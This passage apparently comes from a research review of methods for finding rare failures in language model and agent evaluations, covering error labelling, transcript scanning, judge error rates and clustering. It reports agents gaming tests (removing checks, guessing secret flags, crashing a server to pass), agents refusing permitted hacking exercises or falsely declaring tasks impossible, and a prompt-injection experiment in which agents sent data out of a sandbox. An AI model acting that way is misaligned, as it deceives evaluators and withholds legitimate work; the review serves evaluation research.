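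For each question i, the method adds up the activation of concept c over all the words and word pieces in the text and divides by the text's length. This gives a strength s_ci. If m_i is the model's mark on the question, from 0 to 1, its score for the concept on one benchmark is

score_c = Σ_i m_i s_ci / Σ_i s_ci.

Suppose a concept has strengths of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 on three questions, and the model gets only the first one wrong. Its plain accuracy is 67%, but its score for the concept is 0.2. The final score is the average over all benchmarks in which the concept appears.

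Bohacek and colleagues applied this to Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B on ten benchmarks covering factual knowledge, maths, reasoning and social bias. Llama's lowest-scoring concepts included cooking times, code for checking palindromes and polite rejection of inappropriate requests. A low score means the model did badly on questions whose text activated the concept, but it may still be good at what the label describes. None of the ten benchmarks grades refusals, for example, so the low score for polite rejection is little evidence of how well Llama refuses.

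The method also has no minimum group size. A concept that is active in only one question scores zero if the model gets that question wrong, and a score close to zero counts as a gap. This may help explain why the researchers report more than 10,000 gaps among Gemma's roughly 16,000 concepts.

They compared their results with those of AutoDetect, a tool that had found weaknesses in 43 of the 116 categories it checked. The concept scores for Gemma flagged all 43, but they also flagged the other 73, and a method that flags every category will agree with any list of weaknesses. Repeating the analysis 100 times with a random fifth of the questions left out changed the scores very little (a standard deviation of 0.014 for Llama). This shows that the scores are repeatable, but not that the concepts explain the errors.

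The same technique can also be used to find what a benchmark leaves out, and this use is more convincing because it does not depend on the model's scores. Of the concepts listed for Llama, 314 were missing from all ten benchmarks, including an assistant explaining why it needs more information. A tester could write new prompts about such concepts, but would still miss weaknesses for which the autoencoder has no concept.

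### Ordinary prompts that fail occasionally

An image classifier normally gives the same answer for the same picture, but a language model's rollouts vary. If 10,000 ordinary prompts each have an elicitation probability of 1%, a single rollout of each will produce about 100 failures, scattered among the prompts at random. Spotlight would return the region with the highest loss, but a second set of rollouts would lead it to a different region. Grouping prompts by which models fail on them has the same weakness when each model answers each prompt only once.

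More rollouts help if some prompts fail more often than others, as the Broadwaters found with their safety prompts. If every prompt has the same 1% chance of failing, grouping the inputs can't separate the failures from the successes, and anything the failures have in common can be found only in the outputs.

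## Reading every output with a language model: ErrorMap and agent transcripts

Finding what bad outputs have in common requires reading them, and a language model can read far more than a person can. In per-output analysis, a judge model reads each output separately and writes down what went wrong before any grouping starts, so different errors on similar questions are not lumped together.

### From a wrong answer to a label

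Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, built a method of this kind for benchmark results. ErrorMap looks only at answers that a benchmark has already marked wrong, and it works as follows:

1. The judge receives the question, the wrong answer, the reference answer if there is one, and up to three answers from other models that the benchmark marked correct.
2. It lists what a correct solution needs. For each item it notes whether the wrong answer contains it and how well, with a quotation as evidence.
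3. It picks the first major error, because later steps often go wrong as a result, and writes a short summary and a label in its own words.
4. A language model reads the labels and their frequencies in batches of up to 500 and proposes at most 25 categories. It revises the list with each new batch and checks the final version for overlaps.
5. A language model assigns each label to one category. Steps 4 and 5 can then be repeated inside each category, down to three layers.

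One question asks for all positive integer solutions to a³ + b³ + c³ = 2001. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite found the solution 10, 10 and 1 in all three orders, but its final answer gave only one. The benchmark marked this wrong, just as it would have a random guess. ErrorMap's judge labelled the error "Incomplete solution set".

### What ErrorAtlas found

ErrorAtlas is the list of error categories produced by running ErrorMap on 83 models and 35 datasets, which cover general knowledge, maths, medicine, tables, code and the use of software tools. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues sampled about 10% of the failures for each pair of model and dataset, roughly 7,000 in all. The judge was gpt-oss-120b, and the analysis took about 7,200 model calls and three hours.

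The table lists the 17 categories and each one's share of the errors. The last two columns show whether two reruns produced a matching category. Rerun A used a reworded prompt and a 15% sample, and rerun B used a smaller model and a 5% sample.

| Category | Share of errors | Rerun A | Rerun B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing required element | 15.6% | yes | yes |
| Specification misinterpretation | 11.5% | yes | yes |
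| Logical reasoning error | 9.1% | yes | yes |
| Incorrect identification | 9.0% | yes | yes |
| Computation error | 8.5% | yes | yes |
| Output formatting error | 7.7% | yes | yes |
| Irrelevant or extraneous content | 7.1% | yes | no |
| Factual error | 5.7% | yes | no |
| Incomplete reasoning | 5.0% | yes | yes |
| Counting or enumeration error | 4.7% | yes | no |
| Answer selection error | 4.4% | yes | yes |
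| Naming or symbol error | 3.2% | yes | no |
| Tool or API usage error | 2.8% | yes | no |
| Unit conversion error | 1.8% | yes | yes |
| Inappropriate refusal | 1.4% | yes | no |
| False positive detection | 1.0% | no | no |
| Error detection failure | 0.7% | no | no |

The two largest error categories are leaving out something the task asked for and misunderstanding what it asked for. Together they account for 27% of the errors, and Ashury-Tahan and colleagues consider them the most neglected. Omissions appeared in 82 of the 83 models and 31 of the 35 datasets, yet the researchers found hardly any mention of them in earlier work.

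Some of these omissions are debatable. In one medical example, GPT-4o was asked what the drug Tasmar contains. It named the active ingredient, tolcapone, and explained what the drug does. The reference answer also lists 13 inactive ingredients, including talc and two iron oxides, so the judge labeled the error "Omission of Required Ingredient List". The judge is given the benchmark's verdict that the answer is wrong and compares the answer with the reference. Part of the 15.6% may therefore come from reference answers that include more than the question requires.

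ErrorMap also shows how often a model fails for reasons unrelated to the skill a benchmark is meant to test. On three benchmarks known for hard reasoning (MMLU-Pro, GPQA and Omni-MATH), the researchers found that about 44% of the errors had little to do with reasoning. However, half of these were computation errors, which many people would count as failures of the tested skill in a maths benchmark.

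### How reliable the labels are

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues checked the individual diagnoses by showing them to a second model, Qwen2.5-72B, which accepted 91.1% of them. They checked the categories by having the second model choose between an error's assigned category and another one picked at random. It chose the assigned category 92% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Both tests are fairly easy to pass, because the second model can accept a diagnosis that is plausible but wrong, and a random category is often so far off that a roughly right one is clearly the better choice.

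Rewording the judge's prompt was a harder test. The researchers compared the labels that different prompts produced for the same wrong answers, and read 100 of the comparisons themselves. The labels described the same problem in 75 of them, sometimes in more or less detail, and named different errors in the other 25. Some answers contain several errors, so both labels may be right, but the error count for each category still depends partly on the prompt's wording.

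Coverage, the share of errors that fit one of the 17 categories, was high at 95.2%, partly because the categories are broad. The remaining errors include those in categories that the researchers dropped as rare or uninformative.

The reruns are the most relevant check for rare failures. Rerun A found 15 of the 17 categories and missed the two rarest. Rerun B found only nine and missed inappropriate refusals, among others. These counts are generous, because the researchers matched categories by hand and accepted "Incorrect Data Handling" as a match for unit conversion errors. They conclude that the common categories are stable and that the differences are mainly among the rare ones.

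Sampling can also hide rare patterns. If a pattern accounts for ten failures in the full results, a 10% sample will miss all ten about 35% of the time (0.9^10). A tester with a single benchmark may be able to run ErrorMap on every failure, which avoids these misses, but the limit of 25 categories remains.

### Grouping issues one at a time

Chirkova, Ajayi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge*, also have a judge read each low-scoring output, but ask for the most important issue instead of the first. They then group the issues one at a time. The first issue becomes the first type on a list. For each later issue, a language model is given the list and decides whether the issue belongs to an existing type. If it does, that type's count goes up by one, and if not, the model writes a name and description for a new type.

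The list has no fixed maximum, so an issue that occurs once can have its own entry instead of being merged into a broad category. This suits rare failures better than ErrorMap's grouping, but a single strange remark by the judge can also get its own entry. The order of the outputs may also affect the list, because each type's description comes from the first issue assigned to it.

To test the judges' diagnoses, Chirkova and colleagues wrote down the main issue in each of 297 outputs from 12 datasets, then used another language model to check whether each judge had found the same issue. GPT-4o matched the human diagnosis in 66.3% of cases, Qwen2.5-32B in 68.7%, and Qwen2.5-1.5B, the smallest model tested, in 30.7%.

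Two-thirds is much lower than the 91% reported for ErrorMap, mainly because the test is stricter. A model that checks a diagnosis only has to find it convincing, while here the judge had to independently identify the issue a person had chosen. If an output has several faults, the judge can correctly diagnose one and still fail the test because the person chose another. The share of sound diagnoses is therefore probably higher than two-thirds, but 91% looks optimistic.

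The counts can also be wrong. In a task where a model had to rewrite rude Russian sentences politely, a human annotator and GPT-4o both counted six replies in English instead of Russian. The annotator also counted six refusals, but GPT-4o counted only two.

A more practical test is to fix the reported problem and see whether the score improves. Chirkova and colleagues did this for three tasks, revising the setup twice on the basis of the reports alone:

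| Task and model | Before | After first revision | After second revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding dates, Llama 3.1 8B | 4% | 30% | 62% |
| Sorting words, Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 80% | 86% |
| Recommending films, GPT-4.1 | 78% | 80% | 80% |

In the first report on the date task, the most common issue was that the scoring code had rejected correct answers (29 cases). It expected "(A)", but the model had written "(A) 10/15/1924". In the word-sorting task, a limit on answer length had cut off many lists. The starting scores of 4% and 0% were therefore poor measures of what the models could do.

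### Agents that refuse or give up

An agent's transcript records many decisions, any of which can spoil the result. The UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* reports in full on 6,390 attempts at hacking exercises. Each model tried each exercise ten times, and many transcripts exceed 10,000 words.

The researchers first read failed attempts at ten exercises. They then calculated simple statistics for all the transcripts, which were enough to reveal the worst problem. About 30% of the transcripts from one model, called B4 in the study, were around 800 messages long. In these, 95% of the model's messages were versions of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". B4 usually typed the refusal into the tool for submitting answers, which it called 60,000 times in 710 attempts.

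In its short summary, the AI Security Institute attributed the 10% refusal rate and the 30% policy detector rate to two different agents. In the full study, one model, B5, has both a 10% refusal rate and a 31% policy detector rate, while B4 has the highest refusal rate, at 30%.

Other models gave up less openly. After some initial work, they declared the task impossible, asked the user for help or wrote long farewells, one of which began "My dearest friend". To measure this, the researchers showed GPT-4.1 one message at a time and asked whether the message contained a particular statement, such as that the task could not be solved with the information provided. On ten exercises that no model had solved, three models made such statements, asked for more information or told the user what to do in 20% to 60% of their messages.

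Scanning single messages was more reliable than scanning whole transcripts, but it was expensive. Checking 90 long transcripts for one statement cost about £30. At that rate, checking all 6,390 transcripts would cost about £2,100 per statement, though the total would be lower because some are shorter. The UK AI Security Institute scanned only a subset and spot-checked the results without measuring the scanner's error rates, so the percentages are rough.

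The figures also depend on what the researchers counted. B5 set off the message scans a negligible number of times, although a keyword search found a refusal in 10% of its transcripts. Both results can be right, because a single refusal in a transcript of several hundred messages hardly changes the share of messages that contain refusals, but it is enough to count the transcript in the 10%. For a rare and serious act, such as deleting a database, the share of transcripts is more useful.

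### Passes that should have been failures

ErrorMap cannot find bad outputs that the benchmark marked as correct. In December 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reported on a language model tool it had used to look for such outputs. The tool searched CAISI's old transcripts for cheating, where an agent passes a test without doing the intended task.

On CVE-Bench, agents have to attack a server through a specified security flaw. In one task, GPT-4o was supposed to exploit a flaw that sends the server into an endless loop. Instead, it kept sending random data until the server stopped responding, and the scoring program accepted this as a success. Several models used shortcuts of this kind, often on the same tasks.

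Successful cheating was rarer on the other benchmarks. In SWE-bench Verified, agents repair real software bugs. Out of 498 tasks, o4-mini passed five by tailoring its code to the tests or removing checks, and o3 passed two after looking up a newer version of the code. Removing o4-mini's five passes would lower its score by only one percentage point. On Cybench's 40 hacking exercises, the tool found three successes by GPT-5 and one by o3 that relied on solutions published online.

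Unsuccessful attempts were much more common. All 14 models examined on Cybench tried at least once to guess the secret string that proves an exercise was solved, and some did so in most of their runs. None of the guesses worked. In the score, such a run looks like an ordinary failure, although a developer might well want to know that a model tries to get around the rules.

People at CAISI checked every reported success, but the tool may have missed others. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* explains how the researchers tried to reduce both false alarms and missed cases. They started with deliberately overzealous judges that, for example, flagged every internet search, and then used the false alarms to refine the instructions. Giving the judge the intended solution made it much more reliable, because hacking exercises hide their answers in many odd places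 and a legitimate solution can look like cheating. The final system combines the scores of several judges.

The two governments' institutes and other evaluators have since written a paper on how to build and validate such scanners. According to CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, the paper includes examples made with Inspect Scout, an open-source tool that the British institute developed with Meridian Labs.

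### Docent and the missing packages

In March 2025, the research organisation Transluce released Docent, a tool for searching agent transcripts (Meng, Huang et al., 2025). A user describes a behaviour in ordinary words, a language model looks for it in each transcript, and the tool groups the results.

The best-known example comes from InterCode, a benchmark of hacking skills. Docent showed that GPT-4o was trying to use software packages that weren't installed in the test environment. Transluce reported that adding them raised the model's solve rate from 68.6% to 78%. If the other conditions stayed the same, the missing packages explain about 30% of the original failures (9.4 of 31.4 percentage points). As in the date and word-sorting tasks, the improvement after the fix is better evidence for the diagnosis than another model's agreement with it.

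Transluce now directs Docent users to a plugin for coding agents, and Docent's documentation no longer recommends search and clustering as the main way of working. The user asks a question, such as why a model fails on a certain task, and the coding agent writes a Python script called an analysis plan. Transluce's *Analysis Plans* describes two kinds of step in the script: queries, which select or combine data without a language model, and reading steps, which send each row of the result to a language model with a prompt.

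The documentation's example still relies on search and clustering. A query selects 100 transcripts, a small model summarises the agent's mistakes in each one, a second query collects the summaries, and a larger model sorts them into five to ten categories. The user can now see, edit and rerun the selection and the prompts. Docent can also split each category further until the failures in it are specific enough to fix.

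The example would be poor at finding rare failures. If a failure occurs in 1% of transcripts, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of missing it, and with only five to ten categories, a failure that occurs once is unlikely to get its own. Tracing a claim to its source can also take several steps. Transluce warns that a step can cite only the material it received directly, so a step that groups summaries cites those summaries, not the original transcripts.

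### When most of the flags are wrong

A judge that searches for a rare failure mostly reads good outputs, so even a low false-positive rate can produce more false flags than correct ones. Suppose 0.1% of outputs are bad, and the judge flags 90% of the bad ones (its sensitivity) and 1% of the good ones (its false-positive rate). Among 100,000 outputs, it flags 90 of the 100 bad ones and 999 of the 99,900 good ones. That is 1,089 flags, or 1.09% of all outputs, and only about 8% of them are correct.

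Someone who reports the flagged rate as the failure rate overstates the problem almost elevenfold. If the judge's error rates are known, a simple formula corrects this. Write p for the base rate, s for the sensitivity, f for the false-positive rate and q for the flagged rate. The flags come from both bad and good outputs, so

q = s p + f (1 − p) = f + (s − f) p.

Solving for p gives

p = (q − f) / (s − f).

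In the example, (0.01089 − 0.01) / (0.90 − 0.01) = 0.001, which is the true rate of 0.1%. But the numerator is a small difference between two much larger numbers, so the result is sensitive to small errors in either one. The next table shows the estimates a tester would get from a flagged rate of 1.089% using slightly wrong values for the judge's error rates.

| Assumed false-positive rate | Assumed sensitivity | Corrected failure rate |
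|---|---|---|
| 1.0% | 90% | 0.100% |
| 1.0% | 70% | 0.129% |
| 0.9% | 90% | 0.212% |
| 1.1% | 90% | −0.012% |

An error of 20 percentage points in the sensitivity raises the estimate by less than a third, but an error of 0.1 percentage points in the false-positive rate doubles it or makes it negative. An error that small in the false-positive rate hardly matters when the failure is common. At a base rate of 20%, assuming a false-positive rate of 1.1% instead of 1.0% changes the corrected rate only from 20% to 19.9%.

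The tester has to estimate the false-positive rate from outputs that people have checked. With 1,000 good outputs, the tester will see about ten false alarms, and the standard error on the false-positive rate will be 0.31 percentage points. The correction raises this to 0.35 points, three and a half times the failure rate that the tester wants to measure. Reducing the corrected standard error to 0.02 points would take about 312,000 checked outputs.

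Having people read the flagged outputs, as CAISI did with its apparent cases of successful cheating, takes much less work. In the example, they would read 1,089 outputs and confirm 90. Dividing 90 by the sensitivity gives an estimate of 100 bad outputs in 100,000, with a standard error of about 0.01 percentage points if the sensitivity is known. The false-positive rate then affects only how much people have to read, not the estimate.

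A second judge can reduce the number of flagged outputs to read. If two judges with the same error rates make mistakes independently, and a flag counts only when both agree, 89% of the flags will be right, but the pair will catch 81% of the bad outputs instead of 90%. The gain will usually be smaller because real judges are unlikely to be independent. Two language models may well misread the same ambiguous passage.

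Long transcripts make false alarms more likely. A judge that wrongly flags one message in 1,000 will raise at least one false alarm in 18% of transcripts with 200 agent messages, if its errors are independent. Anyone who counts transcripts with at least one flag needs to measure the false-positive rate for whole transcripts rather than single messages.

Testers can't find the failures the judge missed by reading only the outputs it flagged. In the example, the judge passed 98,911 outputs, ten of them bad, and a random sample of 1,000 of those has about a one in ten chance of including any of the ten. Testers can instead mix known bad outputs into the data and count how many the judge catches. This measures the judge's sensitivity to similar failures, but the judge may catch far fewer of a kind nobody thought to plant.

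## Clustering failures and testing the clusters: FailureScope and a study of crisis conversations

After a judge flags thousands of bad outputs, researchers often use a clustering algorithm to sort them into failure modes. Many of these algorithms return clusters whether or not the data contain real groups, and the common ones handle small groups badly. Both problems affect two recent studies, one of simulated mental-health crises and one of benchmark questions.

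### What clustering does to a small group

K-means needs the number of clusters, k, in advance. It places k centres, assigns every point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats this until nothing changes. The aim is to minimise

Σ_i ‖x_i − c(i)‖²,

where x_i is the embedding of output i and c(i) is its nearest centre.

Every point must be assigned to a cluster, so a rare failure mode gets its own cluster only if placing a centre there lowers the sum of squared distances more than splitting a large group would. Suppose there are 10,000 ordinary failures, spread in a bell curve with standard deviation σ along their widest direction, and eight failures of another kind at distance D from the middle. Giving the eight their own centre lowers the sum by about 8D², while splitting the 10,000 in two lowers it by about 0.64 × 10,000σ². With two clusters, the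 best solution therefore groups the eight with ordinary failures unless D is more than about 28 standard deviations. The required distance shrinks as the number of clusters, k, grows, because each further split of the large group lowers the sum by less.

HDBSCAN groups points in dense regions and doesn't need the number of clusters in advance. It starts with all the points in one group and raises the required density step by step, which breaks the group into pieces. A piece counts as a cluster only if it has a minimum number of points, which the user sets. HDBSCAN keeps the clusters that last over a wide range of densities and labels the points outside them as noise. With a minimum of ten, a failure mode with eight outputs can't form its own cluster, however tightly packed the outputs are. They become noise or join a larger cluster nearby. A tester can lower the minimum, but then more chance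 clumps will count as clusters.

Many researchers first shorten the embeddings with UMAP, which reduces thousands of numbers per output to a few dozen, or to two for a plot. UMAP links each point to its nearest neighbours, 15 by default, and arranges the points in the smaller space so that linked points stay close. In a group of eight, each point has only seven others to link to, so about half of its links go to points outside the group and can pull it toward them. UMAP can also split evenly spread points into separate clusters, and its layout changes with the random seed.

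Researchers often judge the result by its silhouette score. For each point, a is the average distance to the other points in its cluster, and b is the average distance to the points in the nearest other cluster. The point's score is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b).

A point with a = 2 and b = 5 scores 0.6, a point on the border between two clusters scores about 0, and a point closer to another cluster scores below 0. These scores are usually averaged over all points, which hides small groups just as a benchmark average does. If eight points out of 10,000 fell from 1 to −1, the mean would drop by only 0.0016. With HDBSCAN, the mean usually excludes points labeled as noise, so discarding points that are hard to place raises it.

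### Harmful replies in simulated crises

*Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) studied how chatbots can make a mental-health crisis worse. The study started with 18 reported cases of severe harm, three each for addiction, anorexia, depression, homicide, psychosis and suicide. GPT-5 turned these into 2,160 fictional scenarios and wrote the user's messages, in which the crisis deepened in stages. Four models replied (GPT-5, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemma 3 27B and Sao10K Euryale, a community-tuned model popular for role play). GPT-5-mini then judged whether each reply made the user's situation better or worse. It rated 51,693 replies, or 37% of those it judged, as making the situation worse.

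The researchers embedded each harmful reply together with the user's message and applied k-means twice, first to the whole set and then within each resulting cluster. Each time they chose the number of clusters with the highest silhouette score, trying 2 to 15 at the top level and 2 to 10 below it. Top-level clusters had to contain at least 50 replies. This produced four top-level clusters and 15 subclusters of 431 to 11,430 replies each. The researchers used GPT-5-mini to write a name and description for each cluster from 10 to 15 representative replies.

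| Top-level cluster | Harmful replies | Subclusters | Main types of scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggression escalation | 11,612 | 2 | homicide 87% |
| Emotional minimisation | 18,150 | 2 | psychosis 38%, suicide 21%, depression 17% |
| Maladaptive support | 15,396 | 9 | addiction 55% |
| Eating disorder enablement | 6,535 | 2 | anorexia 94% |

The clusters partly reproduce the six types that the researchers built into the scenarios. This is expected when the embedding includes the user's message, because two replies to users who skip meals will be close together even if they are bad for different reasons. One failure may also be split by topic. Three of the 15 subclusters are named "Minimizing Emotional Distress". One consists mostly of suicide and depression scenarios, one of psychosis and one of addiction. Together they hold 20,477 replies, or 40% of the total. Embedding only the replies,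 or a description of each error as Huang and colleagues did for ProbeLLM, would help show whether these are one failure mode.

The choice of k is also biased, because a silhouette score needs at least two clusters and the procedure therefore had to split every top-level cluster. Three of the four split into two, the smallest number allowed.

One subcluster of 810 replies, 98.4% of them from Llama, is more convincing. The replies mostly just repeat "I can't help with that" to a user in crisis, a pattern that a text search could confirm. How many of these replies count as harmful still depends on the judge, which rated the same sentence as neutral in one of the homicide scenarios.

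The judge's errors can also create clusters. The judge saw a description of the scenario, including the harm the conversation was heading towards, but not the earlier messages. The subcluster "Superficial Engagement" has 2,420 replies, mostly from addiction scenarios, in which the model chatted cheerfully instead of addressing the user's distress. A judge that knows what harm is coming may mark down small talk that a clinician would consider harmless. If it does so consistently, the wrongly flagged replies will resemble one another and form a cluster. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues leave a comparison with clinical experts to future work.

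Rarer patterns had little chance of appearing. The smallest subcluster makes up 0.8% of the harmful replies. If a pattern of 40 replies ended up in the largest subcluster, a random sample of 15 replies would include any of them only about 5% of the time. A sample of typical replies would probably include one even less often.

Archiwaranguprok and colleagues argue that the clusters are not artefacts because they occupy separate areas of a UMAP plot. But the plot and the clusters come from the same embeddings. K-means divides the space into compact regions, which will mostly look separate on any map that keeps neighbours together, even if the replies are evenly spread and form no natural groups. The main text reports no silhouette score for the reply clusters, and no repeat of the clustering with another seed, another embedding or resampled replies. The claim that there are 15 distinct failure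 patterns is therefore much less secure than the differences between models, which do not depend on the clusters. GPT-5 produced 8.5% of the harmful replies and Euryale 40.6%.

### Clio and minimum sizes set for privacy

The crisis study adapted its method from Clio, a system Anthropic introduced in December 2024 to study how people use its Claude models without staff reading the conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) had a language model summarise each conversation, grouped the embedded summaries with k-means, and had a model describe each cluster. They found that k-means worked surprisingly well even though conversations form a continuum. But the exact boundaries between clusters on a continuum are partly arbitrary.

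To protect privacy, Clio deletes clusters with too few conversations or too few accounts. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) gives a minimum of 50 chats as an example. With that minimum, Clio would hide a failure that occurs in only 30 conversations. If k-means put the 30 in their own cluster, Clio would delete it, and if k-means put them in a larger cluster, the cluster's description would be about something else. The minimum number of accounts would also remove a cluster of 500 conversations by one person.

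Anthropic does not apply these thresholds in its safety investigations, so small clusters are not deleted, but rare cases can still be absorbed into larger ones. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for identifying rare behaviours such as a single case of extreme misuse. In their main accuracy test, Clio placed 94% of 19,476 synthetic conversations in the right one of 20 categories. These categories averaged nearly 1,000 conversations each, so the result is little evidence of how well Clio handles small groups.

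Large clusters can still help find a judge's mistakes. For each cluster, Tamkin and colleagues compared the share of conversations that Anthropic's safety classifiers flagged against Claude's ratings of how concerning the conversations were. The two disagreed on some clusters, including one about the game Dungeons & Dragons, where the classifiers had often flagged creatures' combat statistics as harmful.

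### Grouping questions by which models fail them

Saban (2026), in *FailureScope*, a single-author preprint from June 2026, groups test questions mainly by which models fail them and only slightly by topic. If the same seven models fail a chemistry question and a coding task, both may require a skill that those models lack. The method works as follows:

1. Collect 2,664 questions from six benchmarks covering maths, science, general knowledge, coding and following instructions, with results for 18 models. Saban ran six of the models and took the results for the other 12 from an archived public leaderboard.
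2. Keep the 1,253 questions that at least one of four leading models failed.
3. Represent each question by 18 numbers, with 1 for each model that passed and 0 for each that failed. Fill each gap with that model's average.
4. Scale this list to length 1 and multiply it by 0.9. Attach a text embedding of the question, also scaled to length 1 and multiplied by 0.1.
5. Reduce the result to 30 numbers with UMAP, and cluster it with HDBSCAN, using a minimum cluster size of ten.
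6. Split clusters of more than 200 questions again, and have GPT-5.4 name each cluster after reading five typical questions.

This produced 25 clusters and left 3% of the questions as noise. To test whether the clusters are useful for new models, Saban left out one model at a time and rebuilt the clusters from the other 17. The task was to rank the clusters by how badly the left-out model did on each, using only a small sample of its answers. The table shows the average Kendall's τ, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0 for a random one.

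| Sampling method | 10 questions | 25 questions | 50 questions | 100 questions | 500 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By cluster | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| By benchmark | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| At random | 0.02 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.80 |

Sampling by cluster clearly beats random sampling at 10 and 50 questions, but not at 25 or 100. The test also favors it by design, because the task is to rank the clusters and a random sample may miss some of them. The results therefore show how few questions a tester needs to score a model on these clusters, but not whether each cluster corresponds to a distinct weakness.

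Saban also predicted the clusters in which the left-out model would fail more than half of the questions. Copying the results of the most similar model gave an AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.74 for a majority vote of the other models. This is good evidence that similar models share weaknesses, but weaker evidence for the boundaries between clusters, because similar models would probably fail similar questions however the questions were grouped.

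### A judge that mistook talk for action

Saban's clearest finding barely depends on clustering. In 630 runs, an agent received a software developer's task that ended with an instruction to send data out of a sandbox, a closed test environment. A language model judged whether the attack had succeeded, while the sandbox recorded whether the agent had made the network call. The table gives the results for two of the three types of attack.

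| Attack | Model | Runs | Success according to the judge | Network call in the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive load | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30 | 100% | 0% |
| Cognitive load | GPT-5.4 | 90 | 73% | 0% |
| Cognitive load | GPT-5.4-mini | 90 | 96% | 0% |
| Split action | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30 | 0% | 30% |
| Split action | GPT-5.4 | 90 | 77% | 92% |
| Split action | GPT-5.4-mini | 90 | 96% | 98% |

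The judge overstated the success rate of the cognitive-load attack by 73 to 100 percentage points. It counted attacks as successful when the agents had described the malicious script or written it as pseudocode without running it. Anyone relying on the judge would have concluded that all three models were badly vulnerable.

The judge also missed successes. Under the split-action attack, which spreads the harmful task over several steps, it found none in Sonnet's 30 runs, although the log shows a network call in nine of them. Saban emphasises the judge's count of zero and describes Sonnet's behaviour as selective refusal. That description fits the 21 runs in which Sonnet refused at the second step, but the nine network calls are the more serious result.

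Saban clustered these results, sorting the nine combinations of attack and model into three profiles. The data has only nine rows, so a reader can see the same profiles in a table.

### How well the evidence supports the 25 clusters

Saban's main statistical evidence for the 25 clusters is a permutation test. It shuffles each model's results across the questions, which preserves the model's pass rate but removes any tendency for models to fail the same questions. In 1,000 shuffles, the silhouette score averaged −0.085 and never reached the real data's score of 0.140.

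However, Saban kept the cluster labels from the real data. The algorithm had fitted those labels to the real results, so they were bound to score badly once the results had moved to other questions. Even meaningless clusters pass such a test. For example, if 1,000 numbers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the lower half is labelled A and the upper half B, the mean silhouette score is about 0.63, even though there is no gap between the halves. Shuffling the numbers but keeping the labels lowers the score to about zero. Saban's test shows that the labels are related to the data, which is true of almost any clustering. It can't show that the clusters are real, though it isn't evidence against them either.

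The run for this test produced 23 clusters instead of 25. This doesn't cast doubt on the large clusters, but the difference may lie in the small ones, which matter most in a search for rare failures. Saban also resampled the questions 50 times and got nearly identical groupings, with an average adjusted Rand index of 0.99 (1 means identical and 0 means no better than chance). The embedding stayed fixed across resamples, so they don't show how much the clusters depend on it. The index compares pairs of questions, and a cluster of ten accounts for only 45 of the 784,378 pairs, so such a cluster could disappear without visibly changing the index.

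The number of clusters depends much more on the settings:

| Weight of the question's text | Gaps filled with | Clusters | Left as noise | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | model's average | 16 | 20.3% | 0.21 |
| 0.1 | model's average | 25 | 3.0% | 0.119 |
| 0.3 | model's average | 14 | 23.7% | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | model's average | 12 | 26.2% | 0.15 |
| 0.1 | zeros | 10 | 0.9% | 0.774 |
| 0.1 | nothing | 13 | 1.0% | 0.562 |

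Saban reports choosing a text weight of 0.1 using the silhouette score, but weights of 0, 0.3 and 0.5 all score higher. Those settings aren't necessarily better, because they also discard at least a fifth of the questions, which tends to raise the score. Filling the gaps with zeros gives a much higher score and discards almost nothing. This isn't necessarily better either, because a zero means a failure, and questions that 12 models never answered would then look alike. The silhouette score is therefore not a reliable way to choose the best setting here, and the data do not clearly favour 25 clusters over 10 or 16.

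The gaps themselves are a bigger problem, because Saban had to fill in 55.2% of the entries, all for the 12 leaderboard models. About 83% of those models' entries are averages instead of results, so for most questions the actual results come mainly from the other six models. Those six include the four leading models, which all failed the same 836 of the 1,253 questions, so their results don't distinguish those questions from one another. The text embedding probably determines much of the clustering. For example, the clusters named after astronomy, anatomy and business ethics differ far more in topic than in failure rates, which are between 89% and 97% for each leading model.

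Those failure rates are suspicious too. At least one leading model failed 98.2% of the questions from MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises, and 91.0% of those from MMLU, a multiple-choice test with four options. All four models failed 71% of the MMLU questions, but if they had guessed independently, they would all have been wrong on only about 32% (0.75⁴). In a cluster about business governance, GPT-5.4 failed 96% of the questions and Claude Sonnet 100%, but the much older Llama 3 70B, whose results came from the leaderboard, failed 7%. An error in marking the six models' answers would explain these results better than a lack of knowledge would.

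If there was such an error, some clusters reflect the marking software rather than the models. Those clusters would still be stable and easy to predict for a left-out model marked the same way. One of Saban's prediction methods had an AUC of at least 0.947 for each of the six models, compared with an average of 0.84 across all 17 models in the test.

Some of the published figures also seem to come from different versions of the analysis. Saban reports that 86.7% of the 25 clusters mix questions from several benchmarks, but 21 of 25 would be 84% and 22 would be 88%. The figure fits 13 of 15, and Saban mentions an earlier version with 15 clusters. In the cluster on scientific reasoning, each leading model failed only 2% of the questions, so at most 8% of the questions could have met the condition in step 2. These discrepancies make it hard to know which clusters the tests support, though they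 don't invalidate the idea of grouping questions by which models fail them.

Saban also applied the method to 363 multi-turn conversation tasks and five models. In one cluster of ten tasks, DeepSeek-v3.2 passed all ten, while each of the other four models failed about nine in ten. Ten is the minimum cluster size, so the method could have missed similar groups of nine or fewer, and it classed 96 other tasks as noise. Saban treats the cluster only as a hypothesis. DeepSeek's perfect score is weak evidence because its passes helped to define the cluster.

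### Why testing a cluster on its own data is circular

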